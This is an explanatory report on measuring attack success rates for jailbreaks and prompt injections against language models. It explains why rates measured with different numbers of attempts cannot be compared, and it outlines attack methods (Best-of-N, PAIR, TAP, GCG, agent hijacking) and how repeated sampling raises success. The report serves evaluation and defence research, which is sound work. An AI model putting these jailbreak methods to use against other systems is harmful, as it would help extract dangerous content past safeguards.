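# Why attack success rates cannot be compared across attackers with different query budgets

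## What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful goals that an attacker gets an AI system to carry out. Researchers, AI developers and government testers use it to describe how well a model and its safeguards resist misuse. A typical study takes a list of 50 to 200 harmful requests, runs an attack method on each, and reports the percentage that succeeded. That percentage depends on both the model and how many attempts the attacker could make, so it is not a fixed property of the model.

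Suppose an attack works on 1% of attempts, whatever the goal, and each attempt is independent. A tester who makes one attempt at each goal will report an ASR of about 1%. Another tester makes 392 attempts at each goal and counts the goal as achieved if any of them works. The chance that all 392 fail is 0.99³⁹², or about 0.02, so this tester will report an ASR of about 98%. Both testers used the same attack on the same model, and both calculated their ASR correctly.

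The number 392 comes from a published experiment that *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) does the same calculation for 90 attempts and gets about 60%.

Measured rates also rise with more attempts, though less neatly. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested five malicious tasks against an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. (If every attack had a 57% chance on each attempt, the rate after 25 attempts would have been nearly 100%, so some attacks must have had a far lower chance than others.) In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes,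 Price and colleagues (2024) gave a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model 159 harmful requests. Asked once in plain words, it complied with one of them (0.6%). With 100 randomly altered versions of each request the rate was 41%, and with 10,000 it was 78%. The rise from 41% to 78% comes from the extra attempts alone, but the rise from 0.6% to 41% also reflects the change in wording.

### From a goal to a rate

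Most of the attacks in this literature are jailbreaks or prompt injections. NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the system's user tries to get around restrictions on what the model may output, such as its training to refuse certain requests. A prompt injection exploits the way applications combine untrusted text with the developer's trusted instructions in the model's input. In a direct injection, the user types the untrusted text. In an indirect injection, a third party plants it in a web page, email or document that the system will later read, and the user is often the victim. Agent hijacking, the subject of CAISI's test, is an indirect injection against an agent, a program in which a model acts through tools such as an email account or a command line.

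Red teaming is the wider practice of testing a system for flaws in a structured way, often by attacking it. It can range from a small exercise by specialists to a very large public competition. In one that CAISI helped to analyse, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models.

Testers measure the ASR for each of these attacks in the same way. The tester starts with a list of goals, each a harmful request or malicious task. One of the 50 goals that Nguyen and colleagues used was a letter to someone's employer making false accusations. The attacker turns the goal into a text and sends it to the target, which is the model together with any filters or other defences around it. Each response the target generates counts as one target call. A judge, which may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model, then marks the response as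 a success or a failure. That completes one attempt. The attacker can try again, perhaps with a text that takes account of the last response, until an attempt succeeds or the attacker reaches the budget, which is the most it may use on one goal. The tester then combines the marks for each goal into a single yes or no, and the ASR is the fraction of goals marked yes.

The same chain can be put in symbols close to those of He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*. Let x₁ to xₙ be the goals, and let yᵢₜ be the target's response to attempt t at goal xᵢ. Then:

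- J(xᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 if the judge accepts the response as fulfilling the goal, and 0 if not.
- sᵢ(k) = 1 if J(xᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 for at least one attempt t from 1 to k, and 0 if not.
- ASR@k = (s₁(k) + s₂(k) + … + sₙ(k)) / n.

ASR@1 is the one-shot rate. In the puzzle, each attempt at any goal succeeds with probability p = 0.01, so ASR@1 is about 1% and ASR@392 is about 98%. These figures count a goal as achieved when any attempt succeeds, which is a common rule but only one of several. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that "attack success rate" sounds like a share of attacks, while the usual formula gives a share of goals. Some studies do divide successful submissions by all submissions, and they also call the result an ASR.

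### The attacks in outline

A handful of methods turn up again and again in the comparisons:

- Template attacks insert the goal into a fixed text that someone wrote in advance, such as a fictional scene or a piece of program code.
- Best-of-N, the method of Hughes and colleagues, sends the same request many times with small random changes, such as scrambled letters or stray capitals, until one version draws a harmful response.
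- PAIR, which Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced, has a helper language model read the target's last response and rewrite the request for another try.
- TAP, from Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, extends PAIR by having the helper write several variations at once and a second model discard the unpromising ones before they reach the target.
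- GCG, from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, uses a model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output, to search for a string of characters that makes compliance more likely when added to a request.

GCG requires access to a model's internals, so attackers run it on models whose weights are public, though the strings it finds sometimes work on closed models too. The other four only require sending text and reading the reply.

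The methods also make very different numbers of model calls. When Chao and colleagues compared PAIR with GCG, they allowed PAIR at most 90 queries per goal and GCG about 256,000. Nearly all of GCG's queries are trial calculations inside the search, and a study that lets the search finish and then generates one response will record the whole run as a single attempt. The run can accurately be described as either about 256,000 queries or one attempt. PAIR and TAP also call helper models, and a count of calls to the target model leaves these out.

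### What the rate is an estimate of

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a 2025 position paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft ask what quantity an ASR is supposed to measure, a question most studies skip. Their answer draws on statistics and on the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things that can't be observed directly, such as how democratic a country is. They treat a reported rate as an estimate of an estimand, the underlying quantity that the tester wants to know. If an attack succeeds on 31 of 100 goals, the estimate is 0.31, and the estimand is the probability that the attack would succeed on a goal drawn from the whole population that the 100 are meant to represent.

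Three things determine the estimand: the success criterion, which defines the responses that count as harmful; the distribution of goals, meaning the kinds of harmful request that matter and how often each occurs; and the attacker's conditions, meaning the access, information and resources the attacker has, including the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues call this combination a probabilistic threat model. The rule for combining attempts then gives the estimand its exact form. The one-shot rate estimates the probability that a single response to a randomly drawn goal meets the criterion, while ASR@392 estimates the probability that at least one of 392 responses does. The puzzle arose because the two testers were estimating different quantities.

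The tester never observes the estimand. An ideal success criterion would be something like an expert ruling on whether each response broke a stated policy, and the judge is a cheap substitute for that ruling. The list of goals likewise stands in for the distribution. Precise definitions don't guarantee a meaningful measurement either. Chouldechova and colleagues remark that one could define harmful behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it very accurately without learning anything about safety.

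On this account, two rates are worth comparing if the comparison meets two requirements. The paper's example is a clinical trial. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% of patients on standard care. These figures are indisputable as a description of the people in the trial. Inferring that the treatment would help other patients requires a decent sample. Concluding that the treatment is better also requires assuming that three-year survival is the right measure and that side effects and cost do not outweigh it.

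Now suppose the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on standard care. Some patients who are alive after two years will die during the third, so the new treatment could look better even if it did nothing. Enrolling more patients would only narrow the margins of error around the two survival rates. The comparison would still fail the requirement of conceptual coherence, which is that the estimands themselves be worth comparing.

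Research on jailbreaks has compared success rates from attacks with very different numbers of attempts. Huang and colleagues proposed a method called Generation Exploitation, which leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. They drew eight responses from each of 49 settings, or 392 responses per goal. A scoring model picked the most promising response for the judge, so each goal had close to 392 chances. The method scored 89% on Llama 2 13B-Chat, an open model from 2023. GCG scored 31% on the same model, with one response per goal at the end of its search. Huang and colleagues concluded that their method was more effective. It may be, but these figures cannot show that, because the first is close to an ASR@392 and the second is a one-shot rate. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a more even test that also gives GCG 392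 chances per goal, using 392 of the strings it produces over its 500 search steps.

The other requirement, measurement validity, is that each rate be a good estimate of its estimand. Either a judge that makes mistakes or a poor list of goals will undermine this. In a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, Chu and colleagues reported ASRs above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities, which OpenAI's rules restricted. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against the policy. Complying with one would have clearly violated it, seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless. Several asked only whether the model was able to help with something, without asking it to do so. A high rate on such a list is weak evidence of how readily the models break the rule.

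### Three claims that rest on the same number

People quote an ASR in support of quite different conclusions, and the conclusions need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that an attack works at all. One genuine success proves it, so the 1% and the 98% in the puzzle support it equally well. Nguyen and colleagues note that a single success doesn't show how consistently the attack works or how much effort it takes. Finding no successes proves much less than finding one. With p = 0.01 and one attempt at each of 100 goals, the chance of seeing no successes is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For this reason, NIST warns that evaluations may underestimate what attackers with "more time, resourcing, or luck" could find.

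A researcher who claims that one attack is better than another needs success rates measured with the same target, distribution of goals, success criterion and query budget. The researcher also has to decide what "better" means. An attack that achieves nearly all goals within a thousand target calls may suit an attacker who can make that many, but an attacker whose account will be suspended after twenty refusals needs one that achieves many goals within five. Most methods also have settings that the researcher can vary. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a rate for one setting "is not wrong, but it is incomplete" unless the reader also learns how the other variants did.

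The claim that one system is safer than another is the hardest to support with an attack success rate. The goals, the criterion and the budget have to match, the judge has to be about equally accurate on both systems' responses, and the attacks have to suit both systems about equally well. Running the same test on both systems does not guarantee these conditions. If a developer has trained the newer system on the test's list of requests, that system will score well on the list whether or not it is safer elsewhere.

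Safety also depends on which goals succeed, which an average doesn't show. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Each task had equal weight in the 57% average. A system that always sent the harmless email but resisted the other four attacks would have a worse average than one that only occasionally carried out the ransom attack and resisted the rest, but few people would call the first system more dangerous. Comparing categories of harm within a single system is even harder, because nobody has calibrated the requests for difficulty. Chouldechova and colleagues liken it to giving a novice's test in one subject and a graduate's test in another, then comparing the marks.

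They do not apply this argument to all red teaming, since much of it is not meant to produce measurements and, in their view, should not have to. Its purpose is to supply an "existence proof", an example of a failure that nobody had thought to look for, and that does not require a success rate. A tester who finds one way to make an agent send a user's files to a stranger has given the developer something to fix, however many attempts it took.

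## How attempts are combined into one rate

The one-shot rate and ASR@k are two of at least four ways in which researchers turn a record of attempts into a single percentage.

Let aᵢₜ = J(xᵢ, yᵢₜ) be the judge's mark for attempt t at goal i. There are n goals, and the attacker made mᵢ attempts at goal i.

- The one-shot rate is (a₁₁ + a₂₁ + … + aₙ₁) / n.
- ASR@k is the average of max(aᵢ₁, …, aᵢₖ) over the goals.
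- The all-k rate gives each goal the product of its first k marks, aᵢ₁ × … × aᵢₖ, and averages over the goals. One failure is enough to lose the goal.
- The submission-level rate adds up every mark on every goal and divides by the total number of attempts, m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ.

Here is an invented experiment with five goals. The attacker makes four attempts at each, then tries goal E ten more times without success.

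| Goal | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Further attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | success | success | success | success | none |
| B | success | failure | success | failure | none |
| C | failure | success | failure | success | none |
| D | failure | failure | failure | success | none |
| E | failure | failure | failure | failure | 10 failures |

The four rules give four different headlines:

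| Rule | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot rate | A and B succeeded on the first attempt | 2 of 5 goals, 40% |
| ASR@4 | A, B, C and D succeeded at least once | 4 of 5 goals, 80% |
| All-4 rate | Only A succeeded every time | 1 of 5 goals, 20% |
| Submission-level rate | 9 attempts succeeded | 9 of 30 attempts, 30% |

An author who wanted the attack to look strong would quote 80%, and a developer who wanted the model to look safe would quote 20%.

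The submission-level rate depends on how the attacker divided attempts among the goals. Without the ten extra attempts at goal E, it would have been 9 out of 20, or 45%. When every goal gets the same number of attempts, this rate equals the average of the goals' individual success frequencies, as *Decision Hijacking* (2026), a study of prompt injection, notes for its own measure. It then estimates the same quantity as the one-shot rate, with less noise. In a public contest, participants decide what to attack and how often, so the two rates can differ widely. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3%, but also finds that most models violated nearly every targeted policy within ten queries.

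The all-k rule comes from research on reliability, where *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced it as pass^k. A customer-service agent has to get every conversation right, whereas in programming one working solution out of k may be enough, because automatic tests can pick it out. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent that succeeds on 75% of trials has a 42% chance of succeeding on three in a row. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) applies the rule to jailbreaks, although most of its repeats are new verdicts from the judge rather than new attempts.

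Some studies count the goals on which every attempt failed. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports ARR@k, the fraction of scenarios in which none of the first k attempts worked, which equals 1 − ASR@k. In the invented table, ARR@4 is 20% because of goal E, where all four attempts failed. The all-4 rate is also 20%, but it comes from goal A, where all four attempts worked.

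A rate's name does not reliably show which rule was used. Chouldechova and colleagues use "Top-1" for what this report calls ASR@k. They point out that the paper introducing GPTFuzzer, an automated jailbreak method, uses the same term for the success rate of the single best template across all goals. If the four columns in the table were four templates, the best would be the last, which works on A, C and D. GPTFuzzer's "Top-1" would then be 60%, while ASR@4 is 80%. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses "top-1" to mean generating only the most likely response to each attack text.

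### Estimating the rates from repeated attempts

A tester who has made more than k attempts at each goal can do better than looking at the first k. If c of m attempts at a goal succeeded, the best estimate of its ASR@k is the fraction of all possible sets of k attempts that contain at least one success. Writing C(m, k) for the number of ways to choose k attempts from m, the two estimates for one goal are:

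- at least one of k succeeds: 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)
- all k succeed: C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Goal D had one success in four attempts. Three of the six possible pairs of attempts include that success, so its estimated ASR@2 is 50%. Averaging over the five goals gives an ASR@2 of 63% and an all-2 rate of 27%.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends computing the estimate for each task first and averaging afterwards. Suppose a tester pooled the first four attempts at every goal, got an average success rate of 45%, and treated that as the chance of success on every attempt. The predicted ASR@4 would be 1 − 0.55⁴, or 91%, but the true figure in the table is 80%. The predicted all-4 rate would be 0.45⁴, or 4%, but the true figure is 20%. The predictions are wrong because pooling treats goal E as if it were as vulnerable as goal A. *Measuring the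 Unmeasurable* (2026) notes more generally that when the underlying success probability varies, the chance that all k trials succeed is at least as high as the pooled calculation implies. By the same reasoning, the chance of at least one success is no higher than it implies.

Repeated attempts must also be able to produce different results. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) warns that a best-of-N figure is meaningful only if the N draws are "genuinely different attempts". Either the attack text has to vary, or the target or its defence has to respond with some randomness. Sending the same text 100 times to a model that always gives the same reply counts as one attempt.

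### Generation Exploitation against GCG

The comparison between Generation Exploitation and GCG (89% against 31% on Llama 2 13B-Chat) set an ASR@k beside a one-shot rate. Chouldechova and colleagues write out what each figure estimates. In slightly simplified notation, with x as a randomly drawn goal:

- α(GCG) = the probability that J(x, y) = 1, where y is one response to x with the string from GCG's 500th step attached, under one fixed sampling setting.
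- α(GE) = the probability that J(x, y) = 1 for at least one y among 392 responses to x itself, 8 from each of 49 sampling settings.

Let q(x) be the chance that one response to the GCG text succeeds, and let p(x, φ) be the chance that one response to the plain request succeeds under setting φ. α(GCG) is the average of q(x) over goals, and α(GE) is the average of 1 − ∏(1 − p(x, φ))⁸, where the product runs over the 49 settings. α(GCG) rises only if single responses become more likely to succeed, while α(GE) also rises with every response added.

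The formula for α(GE) leaves out the scoring model that selected which response went to the judge. When Chouldechova and colleagues ran the judge on every response instead, the rate was only modestly higher, so the simplification makes little difference.

For a matched comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues propose giving GCG 392 chances by using 392 different strings. A tester could instead sample 392 responses to GCG's final string, which would answer a slightly different question because it would test one string thoroughly rather than favor varied strings. Alternatively, each method could be given a single response. The tester would then have to choose one setting for Generation Exploitation in advance, because picking the best of 49 after seeing the results would give it extra chances. Running the plain request 392 times under one ordinary setting would also separate the effect of changing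 the settings from the effect of asking again.

Nobody seems to have run exactly this test on Llama 2 13B-Chat, but a later experiment on another model suggests how much the number of responses could matter. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful requests. The ASR was 37% with one response per request and 79% with 50. The 79% can't replace the 31% because the models differ, but it would be surprising if GCG's rate on Llama 2 had stayed near 31% with 392 responses.

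### What temperature changes

Huang and colleagues also claimed that some sampling settings make a model more likely to comply. The best known of these settings is temperature. At temperature zero, a model always picks the most likely next word, so repeating a request should produce the same response. At higher temperatures, it picks less likely words more often.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2, using the original 100 requests and 49 settings, and added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0. They drew 49 responses for each request at each setting, about 250,000 per model, so they could calculate a one-shot rate and an ASR@49 for each setting.

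On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed near 20% under almost every setting and changed noticeably only at the highest temperatures. ASR@49 rose with temperature and with the two other settings that let the model choose among more words. Raising the temperature from low to moderately high therefore barely changed the chance that a single response was harmful, but made it much more likely that at least one of 49 responses was.

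As the temperature rose, many requests that had been likely to succeed became less likely to, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but not in ASR@49, because a request with a small chance on each attempt has a good chance of succeeding at least once in 49.

In an invented example, 20 of 100 requests always succeed at a low temperature and the other 80 never do. At a higher temperature, the 20 succeed on 92% of attempts and the 80 succeed on 2%. The one-shot rate is 20% in both cases, since 20 × 0.92 + 80 × 0.02 = 20. At the low temperature, ASR@49 is also 20%, because repeating a request never changes the outcome. At the higher temperature, each of the 80 resistant requests has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.98⁴⁹) of succeeding at least once, so ASR@49 rises to about 70%. The all-49 rate falls from 20% to below 1%.

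On the smaller model, Llama 2 7B-Chat, the one-shot rate rose more noticeably with temperature, so a higher temperature seems to make that model's single responses riskier, at least according to the judge. The 13B result still shows that ASR@k can rise substantially with almost no change in the one-shot rate.

### Asking again as a baseline

If plain repetition raises the rate this much, an attack that makes many attempts ought to beat it. Chu and colleagues compared jailbreaks on 160 requests. On Llama 2 7B-Chat, their baseline of one response to each unchanged request scored 31%. Their best attack, LAA, which starts from a template and searches at random for a string to add, scored 88%, and most of the others scored below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same model each unchanged request 50 times at temperature 2.0 and got 83%.

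The 83% and the 88% come from different judges. Chu and colleagues used GPT-4, which counted a response as a success only if it added something to the request, answered it as the attacker wanted and contained the requested content. Chouldechova and colleagues used the classifier that Huang and colleagues had released. Chouldechova and colleagues expected the two judges to mostly agree, but later results give some reason to doubt this. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses from Llama 2 7B-Chat to each of 50 unchanged requests, at temperature 0.8. The ASR was 80% according to Huang and colleagues' classifier, 50% according to a language model following more detailed scoring instructions, and about 42% according to an informal reading by one of the researchers. Some of the responses were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

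Temperature 2.0 probably makes this problem worse. Beyer and colleagues resampled unchanged requests on Llama 3.1 8B and scored the responses with a judge meant to produce few false positives. The ASR peaked near temperature 1.0 and fell sharply above it as the responses stopped making sense. The 83% may therefore be too high, perhaps by a lot.

Chu and colleagues' results include a comparison that avoids the mismatch between judges. Their version of Generation Exploitation sent each unchanged request 50 times under varied settings and counted the request as a success if any attempt succeeded, so it is in effect a resampling baseline scored by GPT-4.

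| Target | One response to the plain request | 50 responses to the plain request | LAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B-Chat | 31% | 72% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 50% | 88% |

Repetition alone accounts for 41 of the 57 points between the plain request and the best attack on Llama 2, but only 11 of 49 on Llama 3. With 50 responses per request on Llama 3.1 8B, Beyer and colleagues found that the optimised attack GCG reached 79% and plain resampling 46%. Plain resampling reached only 65% even with 1,000 responses. Counting responses leaves out the large amount of computation GCG needed before its first response. The better jailbreaks therefore do more than ask repeatedly, but a reader can't tell how much more from a one-shot baseline. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting two baselines for unchanged requests, one with a single attempt and one with the attack's full response budget.

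### Attackers who keep trying

One argument for ASR@k is that real attackers retry. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) argues that attackers can keep sampling until a response is harmful or the budget runs out. This seems right for most jailbreaks. A failed attempt has little consequence for the attacker, and someone who wants dangerous instructions needs only one good answer, so the one-shot rate can badly understate the risk. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

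Someone who plants an instruction on a web page may get one attempt at each agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents read the page, the one-shot rate predicts how many will obey, while ASR@10,000 gives only the chance that at least one will. Someone who wants to share or sell a jailbreak needs it to work nearly every time, so the all-k rate is closer to what matters for them. Researchers disagree about whether to measure reliability, though both sides can be right about different attackers. Monteuuis and colleagues call a reliable jailbreak strictly more dangerous than one that works once by luck. Beyer and colleagues argue that an attack text need not be reliable, because harm at scale comes from the worst responses among many.

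None of this justifies comparing rates with different values of k. If an attacker using Generation Exploitation can retry 392 times, an attacker using GCG can retry too, and would have no reason to stop after the single response that Huang and colleagues allowed. Realism is therefore a reason to give both attackers a larger budget.

Using the wrong k can also reverse a ranking. With one response per request, Beyer and colleagues measured GCG's success rate at 20% on Gemma 3 1B and 37% on Llama 3.1 8B, which makes Gemma look safer. With 50 responses, the rates were 87% and 79%. Nguyen and colleagues found a reversal between two attacks on Vicuna, an open model. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had a 64% success rate when it could draw up to 25 responses, compared with 32% for DeepInception, a fictional-scene template that drew only one. When each could draw up to five, the rewriting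 attack's rate fell to 16% and DeepInception's rose to 66%. The rewriting attack also had one starting point instead of five in the second comparison, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

The ranking of recent agents also changes when the attacker gets more attempts. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, first with one fixed injection per task and then with up to 64 attempts. With one injection, GPT-5.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5%, compared with 2% for Claude Sonnet 5. With up to 64 attempts, the rate was 31% for Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and 95% for Kimi K2, which had started at 0.6%. The attacker revised the injections in response to each agent's behaviour, so the increases reflect both more attempts and better injections.

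## How success grows with the number of attempts

The calculation that turned a 1% chance into 98% over 392 attempts is the simplest model of repeated attacks. It gives each goal a fixed per-goal success probability, p, and treats every attempt as an independent draw. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds independently with probability p. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is close to k × p while k is much smaller than 1/p, so doubling the attempts nearly doubles the chance. After that, growth slows. The chance reaches 50% at about 0.7/p attempts and 95% at about 3/p. If p is 0.01, an attacker needs about 70 attempts for a 50% chance and about 300 for a 95% chance.

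Different goals have different values of p, and ASR@k is the average of their individual chances:

ASR@k = 1 − [(1 − p₁)ᵏ + (1 − p₂)ᵏ + … + (1 − pₙ)ᵏ] / n.

The part after the minus sign is the surviving share, the fraction of goals on which no attempt has yet succeeded. Goals with a high p drop out within a few attempts, so as an attack continues, the surviving goals get harder on average and each further attempt adds less. The rest of the curve depends on how much the p values vary, which the one-shot rate does not measure because it is only their average.

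### Two curves that cross

In a hypothetical example, each attempt on system A succeeds with probability 0.05, whatever the goal. Each attempt on system B succeeds with probability 0.9 for 20% of goals and never succeeds for the rest. If attempts are independent, ASR@k is 1 − 0.95ᵏ for A and 0.2 × (1 − 0.1ᵏ) for B.

| Attempts per goal | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 18% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 19.8% |
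| 4 | 18.5% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 40% | 20% |
| 50 | 92% | 20% |

With one attempt per goal, B looks more than three times as vulnerable as A. The curves cross between four and five attempts, and at 50 attempts A looks more than four times as vulnerable as B. No single k ranks the two systems. If the attacker gets only one or two attempts before someone notices, A is the better choice. If the attacker can keep going, B is better, because 80% of its goals are out of reach at any budget. (B's operator would still want to know which goals make up the other 20%.)

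Real defences can behave like this. *Depth, Not Breadth* compared two of them on Gemma 2 9B, an open model, with 100 goals and 100 attempts at each. One defence, SAGE, instructs the model to assess a request before answering it. The other, LlamaGuard-3, is a separate classifier that screens requests. Only 0.2% of attempts succeeded against SAGE, compared with 4.4% against LlamaGuard-3. But after 100 attempts at each goal, the attacker had achieved 12 goals against SAGE and 10 against LlamaGuard-3. The roughly twentyfold difference in the per-attempt success rate had disappeared, and the remaining gap of two goals is too small to rank the defences.

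### The power law reported in 2024

If curves can have such different shapes, a tester can't work out the rate at 10,000 attempts from the rate at one. Hughes and colleagues looked for a regular pattern that would make this kind of forecast possible. Besides the written requests, they ran Best-of-N on requests put into images and speech, with up to 7,200 versions of each, and varied features such as the font or the background noise. These were the final rates for three of their models:

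| Model | Text, 10,000 attempts | Images, 7,200 attempts | Speech, 7,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

These rates are now history, since all three models date from 2024 and their developers have replaced them. The shape of the curves has had a longer life. Across many models and all three kinds of input, it was close to

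−log(ASR@N) = a × N⁻ᵇ,

where N is the number of attempts and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The left side is zero when every goal has succeeded, and it is roughly equal to the surviving share when that share is small. This relationship is a power law. It appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. The slope b was similar for many of the models, while a, which sets the height of the line, varied a lot.

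For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a power law fitted through the text attack success rates at 100 and 10,000 attempts (41% and 78%) has a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28. It gives 62% at 1,000 attempts, and extending it would give 88% at 100,000 and 93% at a million. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds less than the one before. If all 159 goals had shared the same per-attempt success probability p, a rate of 41% at 100 attempts would have meant 99.5% at 1,000, but the measured rate was only 78% even at 10,000.

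Hughes and colleagues fitted the power law to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the final success rate. The forecasts missed by 4.6 percentage points on average (4.4 for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for speech). They were consistently too low for models whose final rate was high. On GPT-4o, success also seemed to grow slightly faster than a power law.

Some other curves flattened near the end, including those for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to how they graded the attacks. The attack stopped as soon as an automated judge reported a success. If a person later overruled the judge, the goal counted as a failure even though the attacker had attempts left. The flattening therefore doesn't show that these models had reached a limit.

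### Where the power law comes from

The power law is puzzling because the formula for a single goal predicts exponential decline, which is much faster. For large k, −log(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) is approximately (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks by the same factor with every attempt. With p = 0.01, the chance that every attempt has failed falls from 37% after 100 attempts to 0.004% after 1,000. In the curve for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same tenfold increase only roughly halves −log(ASR).

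Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, resolved the puzzle by looking at goals one at a time. They used the Best-of-N data and earlier data from small language models that repeatedly attempted 128 mathematics problems, where the average had also followed a power law. The decline was exponential on each individual goal or problem, as the formula predicts, and followed a power law only in the average.

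The shape of the curve depends on how many goals have a very small p. After k attempts, most of the surviving goals have p below about 1/k, so the surviving share is roughly the share of goals below that threshold. If the values of p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the surviving share would be exactly 1/(k + 1), or 9% after 10 attempts and 1% after 100, which is a power law with b = 1. A flatter curve requires many more goals with p near zero. For b = 0.28, about half of the goals with p below any small threshold must also have p below one-tenth of that threshold.

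Schaeffer and colleagues proved the general result that, for large k and under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of goals near p = 0 is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹. When b is less than 1, this density rises without limit as p approaches zero.

So the exponent depends on the list of goals as well as on the attack and the target. A tester who removed the hardest requests from the list would get a steeper curve from the same model. This also explains an exception in the 2024 results, where success on Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every goal on that model had succeeded at least once within the budget, so there was no large group of nearly impossible goals to slow the rise in the average success rate.

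Their account suggests that a tester can forecast by estimating how p is distributed across goals and calculating the curve from that distribution, rather than by extending a line. But a goal with no successes in 1,000 attempts could have any p from zero to a few in a thousand. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore fitted a distribution that puts the right number of goals in that lowest range, without guessing each goal's exact p. On simulated data with a known exponent, the error in the estimated exponent was about a tenth of the error from fitting a line.

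### Forecasting with a Beta distribution

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) turns the same idea into a short formula. It models p with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The density at p is

pᵅ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ᵝ⁻¹ / B(α, β),

where B(α, β), the Beta function, is the constant that makes the total probability equal 1. The average p is α / (α + β). A small α crowds goals near zero, and a small β crowds them near one.

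The surviving share after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)ᴺ over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)ᴺ simply replaces β with β + N in the exponent, so the average is B(α, β + N) / B(α, β), and

ASR@N = 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β).

For large N this becomes

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N⁻ᵅ,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The surviving share therefore follows a power law, and α takes the place of b. A tester who has measured the surviving share after n attempts can multiply it by (n/N)ᵅ to forecast the share after N.

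The success rate grows faster when α is larger. The paper says at one point that a small α makes risk grow rapidly, but its formula implies the opposite. If an attacker has yet to achieve 20% of goals after 100 attempts, reducing that share to 5% takes about 570 attempts in total when α = 0.8 and about 4,200 when α = 0.37.

The researchers tested the method on the same 159 goals, using all 12 combinations of three attacks, two targets (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts at every goal to establish the true rates. Then they drew 100 of those attempts per goal at random, fitted the distribution and forecast ASR@1000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points.

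A simpler method, which puts each goal's observed success frequency into the formula for a single goal, was off by 12.04 percentage points on average. If a goal has no successes in 100 attempts, this method sets its p to exactly zero and so predicts that no attempt will ever succeed. But the goal's true p might be 0.005, which would make success within 1,000 attempts 99% likely. For random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, scored by one of the judges, the simpler method forecast a success rate of 77% and the Beta model forecast 89%, while the true rate was 93%.

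Nine of the 12 Beta forecasts were too low and two were too high, and the largest miss was six points. The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 cases. In the other three, the paper reports borderline results or too many goals with p close to 0 or 1.

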